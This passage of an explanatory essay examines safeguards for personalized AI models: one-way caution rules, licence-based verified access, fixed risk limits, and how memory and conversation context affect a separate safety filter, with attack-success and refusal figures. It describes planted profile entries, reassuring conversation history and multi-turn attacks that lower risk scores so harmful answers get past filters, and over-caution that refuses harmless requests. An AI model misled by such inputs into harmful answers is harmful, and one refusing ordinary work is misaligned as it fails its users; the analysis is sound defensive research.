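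Extra caution also has drawbacks. In Yildirim's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 applied it mostly to harmless tasks. An outsider who can plant entries could also use a one-way rule to make an assistant useless to its owner. Caution should probably apply only to the subject of the entry. For example, a history of addiction is relevant to a question about bars but not to one about spreadsheets.

Writing the rule down doesn't enforce it, because a model that reads a friendly biography in a user's profile may judge the request safer. A provider could prevent this by estimating the risk twice, with and without the profile, and using the higher figure. The profile could then raise the estimate but not lower it. Nobody has tested such a system with harmful requests, and the second estimate would add some delay.

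### Proof that comes from outside the profile

Under the one-way rule, honest professionals like the locksmith and the nurse still can't get answers they could put to good use, however long they have used the assistant. Verified access would let them prove who they are through something that chatting can't change, such as a professional license or a contract with an employer.

Such a check gives the model better evidence than a profile does, because it requires a document that somebody else controls, whereas a user can forge a profile with patience alone. Suppose, as before, that the odds of a user being a locksmith are 1.5 to 1, and that a license check passes 95% of real locksmiths and 1% of burglars. Passing multiplies the odds by 95, which makes the probability that the user is a locksmith about 99.3%. If burglars learn to borrow or forge licenses and 10% of them pass, the probability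 is still about 93%.

This fits the other rules in this section because the provider changes τ for the account, and the profile still can't change it. In the 2023 framework, the decision belongs to Tier Two, not to the user's own preferences.

Verification proves identity, however, and the nurse's case depended on why the information was wanted. A licensed nurse can be in crisis, and a thief can take over a verified account, so it makes sense to raise the limit only for subjects the work requires, repeat the check from time to time, and keep monitoring the account. For requests that could lead to mass casualties, even 99.3% is too low, because the remaining 0.7% could do more harm than the others do good. The system would also favor people whose work comes with paperwork over those with no license to show, such as novelists and locksmiths in places that don't regulate the trade. Some honest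 users would have to share private documents to get an answer the model might have given them anyway.

### Whether the limit is as fixed as it looks

A limit of 0.35 is only as reliable as the risk score the system compares with it. If a user's history can turn a true risk of 0.60 into a score of 0.30, the answer gets through even though the limit hasn't changed.

CAPTURE partly addresses this with a separate risk filter, the classifier Llama Guard 3, which reads the request and the proposed answer but never the user's profile, and doesn't learn from the user's ratings. Hossain and colleagues used the same filter and the same limit for every memory system they tested, so differences in attack success come from what the model remembered.

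| What the model had in memory | Successful safety attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The user's true preferences, with attacks labeled | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| CAPTURE's profile | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Nothing | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| The full history | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Mostly recent information | 13.5% | 7.5% |

The first row is an ideal that no real product could reach. In the other rows, the choice of memory made a difference of up to 5.5 points, compared with 15 for removing the limit. The limit had the larger effect, but memory still influenced the results even though the filter had no access to it.

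The likely reason is that memory changes the answers that reach the filter. A model that has absorbed the wrong context may write harmful candidates more often, and every filter misses some. Hossain and colleagues chose their limit so that the filter would catch at least 95% of harmful answers in a separate set. If the filter had an independent 5% chance of missing each harmful answer, and all eight candidates were harmful, at least one would pass about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). Real misses are probably less independent, because a filter that misses one answer tends to miss similar ones, but writing several candidates still gives a harmful answer more chances to pass.

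Hiding the profile also does nothing about the current conversation. A filter that reads only the final answer isn't affected by the user's earlier reassurances, but it can miss answers that are recognizably harmful only in context. Reading the whole conversation provides that context but also exposes the filter to everything the user wrote to make the request look normal. Such context misled the small-model probe in the Crescendo study, yet Anthropic's newer filter, which also reads the conversation, held up better against testers than the pair of filters it replaced. Whether reading the context helps probably depends on how developers train the filter.

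A provider could run both kinds of filter and act on the higher risk score, much as the film benchmark takes the maximum of two scores. A misleading conversation could then raise the risk score but not lower it. This would also cause more false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the two together flag up to 2%, and the nurse and the novelist would be affected disproportionately. It is also unknown how well CAPTURE's limit would withstand a direct attack, because the adaptive attacker in that study targeted the memory gate and not the risk filter.
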